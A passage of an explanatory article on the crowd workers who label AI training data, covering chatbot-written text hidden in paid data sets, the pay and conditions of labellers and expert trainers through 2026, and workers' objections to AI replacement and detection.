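These developers all know which text is synthetic, so they can choose the source material, vary the prompts and measure what happens when they change the proportion of synthetic text. A buyer who unknowingly receives ChatGPT's answers from crowd workers can't do any of this.

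### Hidden AI text in paid data

Scientific American cited the EPFL estimate as a warning that AI text could enter training data through crowd work as well as through the web. Veselovsky told the magazine that existing sources of training data were quickly filling up with synthetic text. This problem can affect a paid data set the first time anyone uses it, even without a chain of models trained on one another's output.

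The most obvious danger is errors, which Shumailov described to Williams. How often they occur depends on the task and the chatbot. The Prolific study found that AI-written summaries kept more of the important details than human ones, so AI text does not always make a data set less accurate.

But a chatbot's errors are harder to remove, because many workers may submit the same one. Buyers often ask three people to label an item and accept the majority's answer. Suppose the label is yes or no, and each person is independently wrong 10% of the time. The majority is then wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three instead submit the same answer from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is also wrong 5% of the time. The labels get worse even though the chatbot is more accurate than any of the workers. This is only an illustration, but it follows the same logic as the formula from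 Dohmatob and colleagues, in which shared errors remain however much data the buyer collects.

Hidden AI text can also reduce variety. In the Prolific study of crowd workers, summaries labelled as AI-written were much more alike than the others. If 5% of people would mention some unusual point and a chatbot never does, the point will appear in only 3% of the answers in a data set that is 40% AI text. The study measured only the summaries, so it does not show how much variety a model trained on them would lose.

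The third problem is the spoiled human gold standard that worried the EPFL researchers. Suppose an LLM agrees with genuine human answers 80% of the time, but 40% of the "human" answers are copied from that same LLM and match it perfectly. The measured agreement is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 100% = 88%

The LLM now looks more human than it is, and collecting more answers from the same workers would give the same wrong result. The error would be larger or smaller if the workers had used another chatbot or edited its answers. The argument for this harm relies more on arithmetic than on experiments, but the EPFL and Prolific studies show that its main assumption, that crowd workers use chatbots, is realistic.

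## Heikkilä's reporting on the people who label AI's data

Heikkilä's newsletter of 12 June 2023, "We are all AI's free data workers", was about the crowd workers whom research on contaminated training data treats mainly as a source of errors. Heikkilä wrote that even the most impressive chatbots need thousands of hours of human work to behave as their makers want, and that even then they do so unreliably. The workers earn little and get little recognition.

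Annotators in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for reading passages about violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Perrigo (2025), who broke the story for TIME, wrote in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* that some workers said the job had left them with diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder. By the time of Heikkilä's newsletter, the Kenyan workers were forming a union.

Heikkilä's other example came from Srravya Chandhiramowuli, who was studying data work for a PhD at City, University of London. She described an annotator in India who had to pick out pictures of soda bottles that looked like Dr Pepper. Shops in India don't sell Dr Pepper, so the annotator had to find out what it was. The task looks unskilled only to someone who already knows the brand, as an American teenager would. Chandhiramowuli said annotators also have to work out what matters to the company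 that ordered the labels, often at great speed to meet high targets.

### Is using the web a kind of work?

The "we" in Heikkilä's title means everyone who uses the internet. She wrote that people supply data for free when they upload photos, upvote comments on Reddit, label images for reCAPTCHA or search the web. She took the idea from a paper that four researchers at American universities were presenting that week at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

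*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defined data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The activity has to create or improve data that helps somebody make money. The person doing it need not be paid, or even know they are doing it. Labelling images for a company on MTurk qualifies, and so does writing blog posts that later help to train an LLM. Writing the EPFL summaries might not qualify, since Li and colleagues noted that academic experiments on MTurk do not always make anyone money.

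They sorted data labour by six questions:

- Do people know that someone is capturing what they do?
- Do they know how a company will use it?
- Do they work together?
- Is the resulting data open to the public?
- How easily could someone else replace them?
- Is the activity part of how they earn a living?

The answers affect how much power people have. People can't withhold data if they don't know that a company collects it. Those who write in a language that is rare in training data have some bargaining power, as translators of rare languages do. People whose data is easy to replace can only have an effect in large groups. Wikipedia editors have little control once their articles are public, because companies can keep copies of an open data set even after its creators withdraw it.

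*A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (2023), a shorter account for general readers, makes three main proposals. The first is transparency. Companies would have to disclose where their data comes from, and software might show a Wikipedia editor which products use a particular article. The second is a way for people to give the companies feedback, perhaps through regular meetings like those for shareholders, or through cooperatives that decide on behalf of many people how a company may use their data. The third is a share of the revenue, though the researchers admitted that nobody has settled how to calculate a fair share.

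They also acknowledged that transparency has limits. Volunteers might contribute less to Wikipedia if they knew more about who profits from it, which would hurt its readers too. And knowledge does not help people who can't afford to act on it. Crowd workers sometimes complete tasks that they suspect violate their privacy, because they need the income.

That last point suggests that unpaid web use and paid annotation are different kinds of labour, even if one definition covers both. Other scholars also group them together. The Social Science Research Council mentions people who label data for less than $2 an hour alongside users who check algorithms' output for free, and *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about the contributions of platform users in general. Companies profit from both groups, but someone who searches the web gets an answer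 in return, has no quota to meet and, unlike an annotator who needs the work to pay the rent, can stop at any time without losing income.

The two groups therefore need different things. If AI companies set aside $1 billion a year, 500 million web users would get $2 each. The same money would give 250,000 full-time annotators a raise of $2 an hour, which would have doubled the Kenyan workers' pay. Web users have more to gain from a right to refuse than from a payment.

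Artists and programmers fall in between. They publish work online as part of their jobs, and an AI company can train on it and sell a substitute. Their case for payment is much stronger than that of someone who clicked on a search result. The question about livelihoods is the most useful of the six because it separates the two groups.

### Replacing cheap labellers with experts

Heikkilä wrote about data work again in July 2025, in a Financial Times article headlined "AI groups spend to replace low-cost 'data labellers' with high-paid experts". According to the summary in GenZ News' *Companies like Scale AI are replacing low-cost data labelers*, she reported that Scale AI and similar companies were replacing low-cost labellers, many of them in Africa and Asia, with well-paid specialists in fields such as finance. They were doing so because of the rise of reasoning models, which work through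 a problem in steps before they answer. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* names two more companies making the change, Toloka and Turing. Their experts write code, validate physical theories and analyse simulations.

Much of the demand comes from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an expert might write a problem and a way to check the answer, such as a test that a computer program must pass. The model attempts the problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nobody has to rate each attempt, but a person still has to write problems that the model can't already solve, and fewer people can do that as models improve.

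Readers who discussed Heikkilä's article on the forum Hacker News, in a thread copied on the site frontpage, differed on how well the experts are paid. One programmer had just received an offer of $50 to $90 an hour, and another commenter had seen one of $150 to $210, but neither took it up. A third, who had done annotation work for two companies, thought "high-paid" was an exaggeration for many of the workers. This commenter described a pyramid in which cheap labellers do most of the work and pass smaller and smaller portions up to more expensive people. The comments are anonymous and are weak evidence of typical pay, but the pyramid is plausible, because a company has no reason to pay an expert for work that a cheaper person can do.

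Perrigo made a related point in TIME on 29 July 2025, in response to "Sweatshop data is over", an essay by the startup Mechanize. He agreed that the big money had moved to expert data. But Milagros Miceli, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin who studies data workers, told him that their number was not falling, "quite the opposite". Meta and TikTok still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful posts, and other low-paid work was booming in Kenya, the Philippines and India. Much of it now consisted of checking that existing AI models worked as intended, which Miceli said was done by the same people who used to label data and moderate content.

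Heikkilä and Perrigo can both be right, because one was writing about where companies spend their money and the other about how many people do the work. A thousand experts at $100 an hour cost as much as 50,000 labellers at $2 an hour. A company could double its spending on data, give all the new money to experts and still keep all its low-paid labellers.

### Pay and conditions in 2026

The highest advertised pay for experts has kept rising. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A month later, Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported that platforms such as Mercor were recruiting professionals for $100 an hour or more.

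Those offers are not typical of the whole market. The commercial job board AITraining.jobs compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* from public listings, and on 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to people in the United States, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance the ratio was 12.5, with rates ranging from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

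Workers can also earn less than the advertised rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a platform for training LLMs, and its competitors. Outlier's contractors were mostly not paid for time spent in training and meetings. Someone who is paid $40 an hour for 30 hours and works another ten unpaid makes $30 an hour. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, Chinese platforms often pay only after checking that work meets their standards, so workers can spend hours on tasks and earn nothing.

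Conditions for the lowest-paid labellers have changed much less since Heikkilä's newsletter. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reported from Nairobi that Kenyan labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a data-labelling company, then worked a second job posing as an AI sex chatbot for lonely people who were probably in the United States. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and less restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Another Kenyan labeller, Ephantus Kanyugi, told Rojas (*Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*) that he had received no mental health support for a job that meant looking at dead bodies all day.

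Data workers outside Kenya also report low pay. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI and reported earning less than the legal minimum wage. A degree doesn't guarantee the higher rates either, and in Cameroon, where workers live evidently matters more than what they know. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes highly educated young people in Yaoundé, the capital, who annotate data for international platforms for very little pay and without any rights. One, a student, had spent his evenings for months in an internet café whose generator kept the connection going during power cuts.

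*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study in which data workers took part as researchers, found that the workers object to exploitative conditions, not to the work itself. In November 2026, more than 100 former workers in Kenya were seeking accountability for such conditions, Nabiswa reported in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

### Does low pay drive workers to ChatGPT?

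Williams suggested in June 2023 that crowd workers might turn to ChatGPT because they earn so little. Meyer wrote in Fortune that AI developers were apparently not very good at getting the best out of their hidden workers, and the headline gave exploitation as the reason. If they are right, buyers could get more human work by paying more for it.

The EPFL study gives some evidence against this explanation. The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour, about twice the US federal minimum wage, and still estimated that an LLM had written at least a third of the summaries. But that rate relies on their guess that each summary would take four minutes. Anyone who took ten minutes to read a medical abstract and summarise it unaided earned $6 an hour. Workers may also have brought habits from worse-paid tasks. Most importantly, every worker was paid the same $1 per summary, so the study can't show how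 pay affects LLM use.

How buyers pay may matter as much as how much they pay, since workers on a fixed fee earn more per hour by working faster. At $1 a summary, a worker who uses a chatbot to cut the time from four minutes to one goes from earning $15 an hour to $60. If the buyer doubles the fee, the worker goes from $30 to $120, so the gain from using a chatbot rises from $45 an hour to $90. Better pay could still reduce AI use, because a worker has more to lose by getting caught and less need to rush. Economic reasoning alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

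Experts also have an incentive to work fast. The Hacker News commenter who described the pyramid had negotiated six times a company's regular rate, but earned well only by finishing many more tasks per hour than the company expected. The commenter did not mention using AI. But high pay evidently does not stop every worker from using it. Cox reported that some of the contractors who trained OpenAI's models used AI, and they worked for Mercor, one of the platforms that advertise high rates to professionals.

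An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would offer randomly chosen groups the same task and instructions at different fees, and pay one more group by the hour. They would need about 300 workers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in LLM use from 30% to 20%. The experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* had the right design but varied the instructions and the obstacles to copying rather than the pay.

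Some workers probably use chatbots for reasons other than pay. An annotator who has never seen a bottle of Dr Pepper, for example, might well ask a chatbot to describe one. In that case, clearer instructions would help more than a higher fee.

### The workers' objections

Three months before the EPFL estimate, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared the chatbot's labels with those of MTurk workers. News reports suggested that ChatGPT could replace the people who train AI. Turkopticon, an organisation of MTurk workers that campaigns for better conditions, published a reply.

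Turkopticon's *Beware the Hype* (2023) makes three main objections to the study by Gilardi and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT only on classifying tweets, which is a small part of annotation. They released the study before other researchers had reviewed it. And ChatGPT depended on annotators, who check whether its answers make sense and are acceptable. Krystal Kauffman, who helps lead Turkopticon, also said in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Replace the Underpaid Workers Who Train AI, Researchers Say* that the group's members did not trust ChatGPT to replace them.

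The first objection was fair at the time but is weaker now, since current models can do far more than sort tweets. The second no longer applied once the journal PNAS published the study later that year. The third has held up best. Companies still pay thousands of people to judge what models produce, although they increasingly want doctors and lawyers, which does little to help people who used to label tweets. Turkopticon's members had an obvious interest in the outcome, but they also knew the work better than most of the people writing about it.

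They also worried that widespread use of ChatGPT gives requesters one more reason to be suspicious of workers. MTurk hides workers from requesters, and when a task goes wrong, requesters often assume the workers are bots or unskilled instead of looking at how they designed the task. WIRED reported in 2023 that workers who avoided AI also faced suspicion, false accusations and monitoring.

Even a good detector will eventually flag an honest worker who does enough tasks. If it wrongly flags 1% of human texts and its errors are independent, a worker who submits 200 texts written without AI has an 87% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The risk is higher for someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, because the detector will repeatedly make the same mistake about their writing.

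An accused worker can lose far more than the fee for one task. On MTurk, a requester can reject work, keep it and pay nothing, and Turkopticon has fought against "mass rejections", in which a requester does this to every submission. Rejections also lower a worker's approval rate. Someone with 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections falls to 97% if a single requester rejects the next 30. That would have excluded the worker from the 2025 survey on drones and privacy, which required a rate above 98%.

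Requesters can protect honest workers by paying for doubtful work but leaving it out of the data. The EPFL team did something similar on Prolific when it promised to pay people whether or not they admitted using AI. This is cheap for a one-dollar summary but expensive for a lawyer who charges $400 an hour. Requesters also end up paying people who broke the rules.
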